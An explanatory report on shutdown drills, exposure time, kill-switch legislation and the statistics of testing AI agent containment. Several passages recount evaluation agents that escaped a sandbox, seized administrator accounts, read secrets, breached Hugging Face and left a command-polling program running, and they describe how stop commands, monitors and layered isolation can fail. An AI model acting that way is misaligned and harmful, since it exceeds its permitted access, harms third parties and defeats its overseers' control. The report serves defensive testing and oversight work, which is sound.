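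The second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had put the mirror out of service. This time, responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had taken administrator control. OpenAI rebuilt the mirror and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents had internet access again just after midnight.

The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned unusual calls to the identity system. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets, took over the machine beneath the mirror and created another administrator account.

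On 20 July, OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely. Early that day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried their messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

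For six days, the report of a complete shutdown was wrong because the inventory behind it was incomplete. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point describes the same difficulty on a larger scale in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, saying that people would have to find every copy of an AI system before they could shut it down. A company can rehearse this search by having a tester start a harmless workload with an unfamiliar name and very little traffic, without telling any of the responders. If the workload is still running when they report a complete halt, their inventory is incomplete.

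Drills should also cover the decision to restart a run. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A drill could require the person who approves the restart to name each fault, its repair, and the test that showed the repair worked.

### Exposure time

Exposure time is how long an agent can act outside its limits before the company stops it:

exposure time = detection + triage + decision + halt

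Detection ends when an alert reaches a person, who then works out what it means during triage. The decision ends when someone with the authority to order a halt does so, and the halt is complete when the agent's last access stops working.

Suppose a tester runs a drill on the invented cluster at two in the morning. A script in one sandbox scans addresses the rules forbid. The tester has also copied a test account's token to a second machine, as an agent might.

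| Stage | What ends it | Clock | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The pager sounds | 02:10 | 10 |
| Triage | The engineer traces the scan to one sandbox | 02:30 | 20 |
| Decision | A manager orders a halt | 03:00 | 30 |
| Halt | The copied token expires | 04:00 | 60 |

The exposure time was 120 minutes. All 400 sandboxes had stopped by 03:05, so measuring only the sandboxes would have given 65 minutes. But the identity system had renewed the copied token just before the engineer revoked the account at 03:00, and the token worked for another hour.

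Timing each step separately shows where an improvement would help most. Doubling the sensor's speed would save only five minutes. If the engineer could order a halt without waking a manager, the decision might take five minutes instead of 30, and the total would fall to 95 minutes. If tokens also expired after ten minutes, it would fall to 45.

OpenAI's published times are less complete. About eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert on 19 July, and responders began to stop the runs five and a half hours after that. The company does not say how those hours were split between triage and decision, or when the last run ended. A faster sensor might not have been enough, since the alert of 27 June came quickly and the run still continued.

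Testers should confirm the halt independently of the stop command's report. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have no access and are doing nothing. The article also recommends testing agents as a team. In the invented cluster, the command might report that it has stopped 400 of 400 sandboxes while the servers that run the model still receive requests from two addresses. The engineer would then know that an agent, or a program started by an agent, was running somewhere not on the list.

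A tabletop discussion costs less than a live drill but answers fewer questions. In Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, an OpenAI spokesperson describes preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Such an exercise can reveal that two managers each think the other has the authority to stop a run, but not how long the engineer takes to wake up or whether the stop command still works.

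### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

OpenAI has since set a goal for its new monitors, which examine a model's chain of thought and actions, to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. OpenAI presents these as goals and expectations and gives no measured response times.

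If staff met both targets, they would order a pause within an hour of the monitor's finding. If the same limits had applied to the security alert of 19 July, the order would have been due by 13:03. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, so a prompt halt would probably have prevented that.

The second target also means that staff who are unsure need a reason to let the activity continue, where before they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. This is a clear improvement, but it may not have been enough on 27 June. The responders had an explanation for the port sweep, because it came from an evaluation in which agents were supposed to hack things. Tired staff could easily treat an explained alert as a false one. A company that runs hacking evaluations should therefore drill this case, with one scan of a permitted target and a similar scan of its own network. Staff pass if they let the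 first continue and stop the second.

Another drill should test what happens when nobody answers an alert. The engineer agrees in advance to ignore the pager, and the tester measures how long the alert takes to reach a deputy or trigger an automatic halt.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on a new kind of misbehaviour. The claim also covers only detection. OpenAI's responders received an alert two weeks before the breach, but the run continued.

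A rule that favours pausing will produce some unnecessary pauses. If the invented company had four false alarms a week and each stopped the evaluations for an hour, it would lose 4 of 168 hours, or about 2 per cent of its evaluation time, which seems acceptable. The larger danger is that staff who see this many false alarms will start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly, which is another reason to mix staged incidents with the real alerts.

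### Four levels of pause

A company can stop an agent at several levels, and each leaves something running.

| Level | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a class of workload | Every run of one evaluation, or every run of one model | Programs that agents have started elsewhere, and use of stolen credentials |
| Revoke identities | New logins, and existing access once the tokens stop working | Code that needs no login, and accounts that nobody has linked to the agents |
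| Cut network links | Traffic between the agents and other systems | Programs on both sides of the cut |
| Cut power | Everything on the affected machines | Everything on other machines |

The first level disrupts other work the least, but the engineer has to know which workloads to stop. Cutting the network makes more sense when nobody yet knows which agents are involved. On 19 and 20 July, OpenAI used the first three levels within about a day. It stopped the runs, removed the agents' accounts and at first denied all outbound traffic from the sandboxes. OpenAI's write-up does not mention cutting power.

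The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown capability so that they can quickly "pull the plug" on an agent, CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. The NCSC says this may mean restricting network access and cutting the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. The model usually runs outside the sandbox, so an agent that loses this link cannot choose another step, though a command it has already given may still finish. The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

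None of the four levels undoes what an agent has already started. In an example from Gulf News, stopping an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system may not cancel the payment. The attack on Hugging Face included a more dangerous case. On 11 July, agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's machines that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had halted every agent that evening, the new commands would have stopped, but the program could have kept running until somebody at Hugging Face removed it. A drill should therefore end by listing everything the test agent started and checking that each item has finished or been cancelled.

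The order of the steps also affects the exposure time. If the engineer halts the sandboxes at 03:00 but revokes the accounts only at 03:30, a copied token could keep working for up to 30 minutes longer. One command that does both would avoid the delay, but the company would need to test each half separately, because engineers could see the sandboxes halt and not notice that the revocation had failed.

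### Emergency stops and what they cost

Factories have used emergency stops for much longer than AI companies. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- category 0: cut the power to the machine's moving parts at once
- category 1: bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power
- category 2: bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on

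Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A machine in a category 2 stop still has power and could start moving again.

For the invented cluster, opening the circuit breakers without warning is like a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the training program would save its work before the breakers opened. A software command that freezes the agents but leaves the machines on resembles a category 2 stop. Freezing the agents is often best for an investigation because it preserves the machines' memory as evidence. But an agent that has taken control of a machine may be able to undo the freeze, so the company should not count the freeze as an emergency stop.

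The difference between an abrupt stop and a controlled one matters most for training. A training run saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and an abrupt stop destroys the work done since the last one. Suppose the cluster has 1,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, and the run saves a checkpoint every hour. A power cut destroys half an hour of work on average, worth $1,500, and at most an hour of work, worth $3,000. If the run then takes two hours to restart, the idle accelerators cost another $6,000. A controlled stop that takes five minutes to save a checkpoint would avoid the lost work but not the cost of restarting.

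So the company would save about $1,500 on average by giving the agents five more minutes. The delay is worth that saving if an agent is already cut off from the network, but not if it is copying secrets. A controlled stop also needs a deadline, after which the breakers open even if the program hasn't finished saving. Otherwise, a program that hangs, or an agent that interferes with it, could delay the stop indefinitely.

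The losses can be much larger than this. They grow with the number of accelerators, and days of work may disappear if the power fails while the program is overwriting its only good checkpoint. Some hardware may not restart. A company that has never rehearsed a power cut doesn't know which of these will happen, so its engineers may hesitate in an emergency. Interrupting an evaluation does far less damage, since staff can usually rerun its tasks.

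### How often a rarely used stop fails

An emergency switch may sit unused for years, and a fault in it can go unnoticed all that time. Safety engineers in industry estimate the risk with a simple formula:

average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval / 2

The failure rate here counts only dangerous undetected failures, which would stop the switch from working and stay hidden until somebody tests or needs it. The formula divides by two because a fault goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average, as with the yearly segmentation tests. This approximation works when the failure rate multiplied by the interval is much less than one.

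Suppose the cluster's power cut-off has 0.02 such failures a year, or one every 50 years. With a perfect test every year, its probability of failure on demand is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, so it would fail in one emergency out of a hundred.

Few tests are perfect. A test might show that pressing the button sends a signal to the breakers, for example, without showing that every breaker opens. If the yearly test finds only 70 per cent of faults, and the other 30 per cent persist until engineers replace the equipment after ten years, each group needs its own interval:

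0.02 × (0.7 × 1 / 2 + 0.3 × 10 / 2) = 0.007 + 0.030 = 0.037

The switch is now almost four times as likely to fail, and about four-fifths of the risk comes from faults that the test cannot find. Running the same test every month would lower the probability of failure only to about 0.031. A yearly test that found 90 per cent of faults would lower it to 0.019. Companies that want a more dependable switch should usually improve a weak test before running it more often.

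The formula suits relays and breakers, which wear out at a fairly steady rate. Software stop commands tend to fail because somebody has changed something, such as the scheduler or the permissions of the account that issues the command. Nobody has published a good failure rate for them. If changes broke the command twice a year on average and only a yearly test could reveal it, the command would be broken 57 per cent of the time (by the exact calculation, since the simple formula doesn't work at that rate). With a daily test, it would be broken about 0.3 per cent of the time. A daily test is easy to arrange, because a program can start a dummy evaluation, halt it with the real command and check that it has stopped. Engineers should also run this test after every change to the scheduler or the identity system.

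### Testing one rack or a spare circuit

A full test of the power cut-off stops everything on the racks, so companies will want to run it rarely. Partial tests can find many of the same faults with much less disruption. Chemical plant operators similarly test emergency valves by moving them a small part of the way to show that they have not stuck.

Suppose the invented cluster has 20 racks, each with its own breaker, and one emergency button that opens them all. Engineers could move the work off one rack, set the button to affect only that rack, and press it. A separate power meter should then show that the rack draws no power. This tests the button, much of the shared wiring and one of the 20 breakers. If the engineers choose a different rack each month, they will test every breaker in 20 months.

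They need to test every breaker. If each breaker has a 0.01 chance of failing on demand and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one rack stays on is about 18 per cent, and a dangerous agent may need only one.

It is safer still for the engineers to connect a heater to a spare circuit and check that the emergency button turns it off. No AI workload loses power, so they can do this every week. But the test does not show that the racks are wired as drawn, or that they have no second supply. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that data centres have backup systems to keep workloads running during an outage. A backup battery would therefore keep a rack running after someone pressed the emergency button, and only a test on a real rack would reveal this.

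The formula also shows how partial and full tests can work together. If a monthly partial test finds half of the faults and a full test every two years finds the rest, the probability of failure on demand is:

0.02 × (0.5 × 1/12 / 2 + 0.5 × 2 / 2) ≈ 0.010

This is about the same as with a perfect test of the whole cluster every year. The company needs only half as many full shutdowns and can schedule them for maintenance periods when the racks have to be off anyway.

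The Indian Express also reports that most experts consider kill switches for AI impractical, partly because the systems run in many data centres around the world. This is a strong objection to a single switch for a widely used product, but it has less force for an unreleased model in one evaluation cluster, where the company can know every machine and test every breaker.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

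A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 9917, would require some AI companies to have a pause mechanism. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident.

A copy of the bill dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), tells the Department of Homeland Security to write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to:

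- stop a model from producing output
- end all users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. After certain incidents, including when an AI system sabotages a shutdown instruction, the department could order a company to act. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

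The bill contains no express duty to test the shutdown capability or hold drills. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance by an audit, an inspection or similar means, so verification comes only after an emergency. The department would also publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could recommend drills, and it might decide that a company cannot "maintain" a capability without testing it. But as the bill is written, a company could install a switch and never test it. The invented cluster's power cut-off would have a failure probability of about 0.1 after ten years without a test.

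The four required abilities also concern the model and its users. The bill does not mention revoking credentials an agent has stolen or finding programs it has left on other people's machines, and a company could stop a model completely without doing either.

It is also unclear whether the bill would cover an incident like OpenAI's. It applies to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that they offer to others and that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company's systems, since the bill defines red-teaming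 as testing in a controlled environment. It would be harder to argue that the bill covers an incident whose main model was never on sale.

Critics doubt that such a law would help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that companies might do no more than the government requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". The lack of a testing requirement strengthens this criticism, because a company could comply with a switch that doesn't work. Requiring companies to run regular drills and report the measured exposure times would partly address it, although they could still choose easy drills.

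On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, ITPro reports.

California may come closer to requiring tests. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the creation of an expert panel to study, among other things, a kill switch for advanced AI. Gulf News reports that the panel's recommendations are to cover emergency shutoffs and independent checks of whether they work. The panel can only recommend such checks, so the state would have to take a further step to make them a legal requirement.

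## How much a passed test supports

If a company runs an agent 300 times in its sandboxes and finds no escapes, the true escape rate could still be too high for a company that does hundreds of thousands of runs. A simple formula shows how high the rate could be if the runs are independent and somebody would have noticed an escape. Containment tests often don't meet one or both of these conditions.

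### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one run ends in an escape. If the runs don't affect one another, the chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

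p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the escape rate of 3/300, or 1 per cent, after 300 runs without an escape. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and limited it to samples of more than 30. After five runs without an escape, the rule gives 60 per cent, while the exact bound is 45 per cent.

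A bound of 1 per cent is weak at the scale AI companies work at. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, and an escape rate of 1 per cent would have meant about 1,400 escapes. A company would need 300,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 100,000. According to Anthropic, the runs in its incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even at ten hours a run, completing 300,000 runs on the invented cluster's 400 sandboxes would take more than ten months.

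The bound also assumes that the company would have noticed every escape. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking, before accepting a count of zero, how thoroughly a study's researchers looked for harm. If monitors detect only half of all escapes, the chance that n runs produce no alert is (1 − p/2)ⁿ, and the bound for 300 runs doubles to 2 per cent.

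The rule of three doesn't account for anything the company knew before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent. An older agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients, and an analysis that starts from this figure gives a bound of 0.11 per cent. For containment, earlier experience may instead raise the estimated risk, because a company whose last package mirror let agents out has reason to expect trouble from the next one.

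Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can mislead when used in another calculation. In a screening programme for newborns, about 13,000 correct negative results came before the first positive one. The chance that the baby who tested positive had the disorder is 1.8 per cent if the rule's upper bound is used as the false-positive rate, but 5.3 per cent with their best estimate of that rate. A company that used the upper bound as its false-alarm rate would likewise underestimate the chance that an alert was real.

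### Sampling runs or probing the environment

Anthropic's first count found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance that a random sample of 300 runs includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.013

A reviewer who read 300 transcripts would therefore have had a 98.7 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding an affected run, the reviewer would have had to read about 55,000.

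A single attempt to connect to an outside server from the faulty environment would have exposed the open path, which was there whether or not a model used it. Checking a sample of runs for damage can miss the path, because damage occurred in very few runs. A company has to repeat this connection test in every environment, but it has far fewer environments than runs.

The six runs were not independent either, since four came from one scenario. Suppose a company runs three scenarios 100 times each and sees no connection to the internet. If the network settings stay the same within each scenario, the company has tested only three configurations. The repeat runs add little, just as sending the same packet to a firewall 300 times is little better than sending it once. Three clean results are compatible with faults in up to 63 per cent of configurations.

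Anthropic's first count was also incomplete, and the total later rose to seven. Changing six to seven in the formula would not correct the result, because the additional run came from a set that the first search had missed. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would not help either, because that search went far beyond hacking evaluations. The 1.3 per cent illustrates the weakness of small samples and is not an estimate of how often Anthropic's containment fails.

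### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in an airliner. They considered a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

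t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent. An even chance of a billion hours without a failure would first require observing a billion such hours, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

The test doesn't contain enough information for better statistics to solve this. An engineer can claim more only by starting with a strong belief that other evidence justifies. A good record with similar systems helps less than one might expect. If a method has worked n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, if a company's last ten sandboxes all held, the chance that the next one will fail is still one in 12.

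Finding and repairing faults also brings diminishing returns. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, engineers corrected faults as tests revealed them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Tests tend to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults may cause failures very rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

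A repair can introduce a new fault, so clean runs from before it are weaker evidence about the repaired system. OpenAI's rebuilt mirror shows how little a few successful checks after a repair can establish.

Some faults never appear in a test, however long it lasts. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a guide to software that does many things at once, warns that a bug may have zero probability of occurring on a particular test setup. For example, if a replica leaves out an old account that exists in the real system, tests on the replica can't reveal that an agent can use that account.

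Littlewood and Strigini (2011) maintained their earlier conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Cheaper computing now allows much longer tests, but this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the program that judges each result is correct. In a containment test, that program might be the monitor that labels a run "clean".

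### An attacker who learns from failure

The rule of three assumes that the result of one run doesn't affect the next, but an adaptive attacker changes its method after each failure. If it can keep notes or pass them to others, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

Suppose one in 10,000 possible requests to the package mirror opens a route to the internet. A tester who sends 300 random requests has about a 3 per cent chance of finding it, but 400 agents that share notes and never repeat a request can try all 10,000 in 25 requests each. Once one agent finds the route, the others can use it immediately, and the escape rate jumps from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. An average escape rate measured before the discovery therefore doesn't predict the rate afterwards.

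OpenAI reports a similar sequence in the attack on Hugging Face. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose its files, and agents in separate evaluations then reproduced the technique. These runs therefore should not be counted as independent trials.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules or following an attacker's instructions. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. That percentage does not carry over to containment, because these defences differ from firewalls and permissions. The study is still a strong reason to distrust a low escape rate measured only with a fixed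 list of attacks.

Counting safeguards can't replace testing them. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) argued that a good measure should reflect a system's ability to resist attack, while the security levels of the time at best reflected how extensive its safeguards were. A company testing containment should report how hard the attacker tried as well as how often it failed. Finding no escapes in 300 runs is much stronger evidence if the agents could share notes, read the mirror's documentation and work for 30 hours each than if each had ten minutes.

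The rule of three still works well for parts of the system that nobody is trying to defeat. If 300 test alerts sent at random times all reach the pager, the company can reasonably claim that at most 1 per cent of such alerts go missing. That claim doesn't cover alerts about an agent that has learned how to block them.

### Layers that fail together

If a company cannot show that any single component is reliable enough, it can use several. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

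Suppose two layers of containment each fail to stop 1 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, of attacks get past both. But suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both layers at once. That shared cause alone lets through 0.1 per cent of attacks. The layers' separate failures coincide in another 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008 per cent. The total is about 0.11 per cent, roughly ten times the figure for independent layers.

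Adding a third layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still let through 0.1 per cent. Reducing the shared part from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would cut the total for two layers to about 0.02 per cent. Removing a shared cause can therefore help more than adding another layer.

Layers can fail together even if different people built them and they share no parts. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason was that some inputs were difficult for every version. Suppose 2 per cent of attacks are difficult, and each of two layers has a separate 50 per cent chance of stopping a difficult attack and always stops the others. Each layer then fails 1 per cent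 of the time, but both fail together 0.5 per cent of the time, which is 50 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

The containment failures of 2026 include several examples of shared causes. At OpenAI, the secret store held credentials for the security sensors, so access to the store also put the alert route at risk. At Anthropic, Mythos 5's reasoning that it was in a simulation also led a monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. One fault can also affect several companies. According to a commentary in SC Media, OpenAI had a similar incident in an environment from Irregular, Anthropic's partner. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed stemmed from the same underlying issue.

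OpenAI now plans two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. To test whether the layers are separate, engineers can list everything that both depend on, such as an administrator's account, a configuration file or a software supplier. They can then switch off the sandbox layer in a replica and attack the cluster layer alone, because the sandbox layer may otherwise block every attack and leave the cluster layer untested.

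### When a result expires

A scoped claim includes a date because the system and its attackers change. Some changes invalidate only part of the evidence, so a company does not always need to repeat every test.

| Change | Results that expire | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or a later checkpoint | Failed escape attempts, and the monitors' success in detecting misconduct | Escape attempts and monitoring drills with the new version |
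| A new prompt or agent program | Measurements of how often the model oversteps | The same behavioural tests |
| A changed firewall rule or permission | Claims about every route that the change could affect | The reachability calculation and the probes |
| A new shared service | Claims that agents cannot reach the internet or one another | The same checks, with the tester in control of the new service |
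| A newly published software flaw | Claims about systems that run the affected version | A version check and, in a replica, the exploit |
| A new on-call team or pager | Response times | An unannounced drill |

A model can change considerably within one training run. OpenAI found that probing of infrastructure outside the task increased during one of the runs that produced the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A test of an early checkpoint could therefore have given false reassurance about a later one. Test results also depend on the software the model runs in. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1 per cent of its baseline when OpenAI used the production version of its coding agent, Codex, with its system prompt. A good result with those safeguards would not apply to an evaluation without them.

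Small changes are easier to assess than large ones, but only if engineers understand how the parts interact. Littlewood and Strigini warn that some large systems reach a point where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as improve it. A company that changes the mirror, the identity system and the firewall on the same day will find it harder to tell which change caused a failed probe.

### Records that allow old runs to be rechecked

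Sometimes a company learns months later that a test environment was faulty. It then needs to know which runs used that environment, and a statement that "the environment was isolated" is useless for this purpose. The SC Media commentary recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of each run, containing:

- the version of the environment and of the program that ran the test
- the network rules actually in force
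- the permitted targets
- the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the environment
- an identifier for the stored evidence

A containment test should also record the attacker's starting position, any help it received, its time and token limits, and the result of every probe, including permitted connections that succeeded.

Suppose engineers discover in December that version 12 of the invented cluster's firewall rules contained an error. Good records would let them list every run under version 12 and search those runs' network logs, instead of having to reconstruct the cluster's history from old messages and people's memories.

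The company must keep evidence long enough to investigate incidents it discovers late. Anthropic identified its January incident in August, so deleting transcripts after six months could have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked for it. Storing full transcripts is expensive and may create privacy risks, but a company can keep the short record of each run for much longer.

The commentary also recommends two contract terms for companies that buy tests from outside evaluators. The first would require the evaluator to tell a customer about a serious fault in any environment that the customer's runs used, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The second would let the customer ask which of its past runs were affected. Both terms seem reasonable, particularly for smaller customers with little influence over an evaluator.

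### Linking a claim to its evidence

An assurance case consists of a claim, a body of evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Without the argument, a company can present many test results that never address the claim.

Suppose the company claims that "on 1 December 2026, an agent that controlled one sandbox and the package mirror could exchange data only with the approved registry". It might argue that data could travel elsewhere only if the rules allowed it, the equipment failed to enforce the rules, or somebody had changed them since the tests. The company would then need evidence against each possibility.

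| Part of the claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The rules allow no other route | A reachability calculation | The inventory may omit a connection |
| The equipment enforces the rules | Probes from the sandbox and the mirror | An untried kind of traffic may get through |
| The rules have not changed | A comparison of current and tested settings | A device may report settings that it does not enforce |

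If the company is 95 per cent confident in each of the three parts, its doubts could add up to 15 per cent, so it can only be sure of 85 per cent confidence in the whole claim. An argument with more parts would leave even less.

An assurance case can also combine evidence about how engineers built a system with evidence from running it. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe a theory for doing this. Good engineering practice gives some confidence that a program has no faults at all, and failure-free operation adds to that confidence. Let q be the initial probability that there is no fault, and let f be the chance that a fault, if there is one, causes a failure in any given run. The probability of n clean runs is

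q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The probability that there is no fault, given n clean runs, is q divided by this total. Suppose q is 90 per cent and there are 300 clean runs. If a fault would cause a failure in 1 per cent of runs, the test is strong evidence against it, and confidence that there is no fault rises to 99.5 per cent. If a fault would cause a failure in only 0.01 per cent of runs, the test is almost no evidence against it, and confidence rises to just 90.3 per cent.

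The conclusion then depends heavily on the starting figure of 90 per cent, which is hard to justify. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence of how well recommended engineering practices work. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The starting figure for containment is likely to be even less certain, so a company should show how its conclusion changes when q is lower.

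### Continuous automated tests and independent tests

OpenAI plans to use its own models to test its research environments regularly for weaknesses in software, shared services and configuration. It wants to move towards continuous, autonomous red teaming. So far, it has done initial assessments through its existing security and red-team processes.

Frequent testing is the best way to deal with results going out of date because it shortens the time a new fault goes unnoticed. Capable models may also find complicated routes that a fixed script would miss, as they did on UK AISI's research platform.

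But frequent tests can make containment seem more certain than it is. An hourly probe that passes for a year produces 8,760 clean results, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.04 per cent. If every probe tries the same connection from the same sandbox, the results show only that this connection has usually stayed closed, and they provide no evidence about an untested route through the mirror.

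When a company tests its own containment, a single mistake can also undermine both the containment and the test. If its engineers wrongly believe that a service has no internet access, they may leave that service out of both the firewall rules and the automated tests. An independent tester is more likely to question that belief. But independence is not enough, as the SC Media commentary points out, because a competent outside evaluator can also have a faulty environment, as Irregular did.

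The two kinds of test should therefore serve different purposes. Automated tests can check known boundaries every hour and after every change. Independent testers can look for missing boundaries at longer intervals and after major changes, such as a new shared service or a much more capable model.

Independent testers should also test the automated system itself. They could secretly introduce 30 faults into a replica, such as an open port, an excessive permission or a broken stop command, and count how many the system reports. If it reported all 30, the rule of three would put its miss rate for faults of that kind at no more than about 10 per cent. If it missed several, a year of clean hourly results would deserve much less trust.
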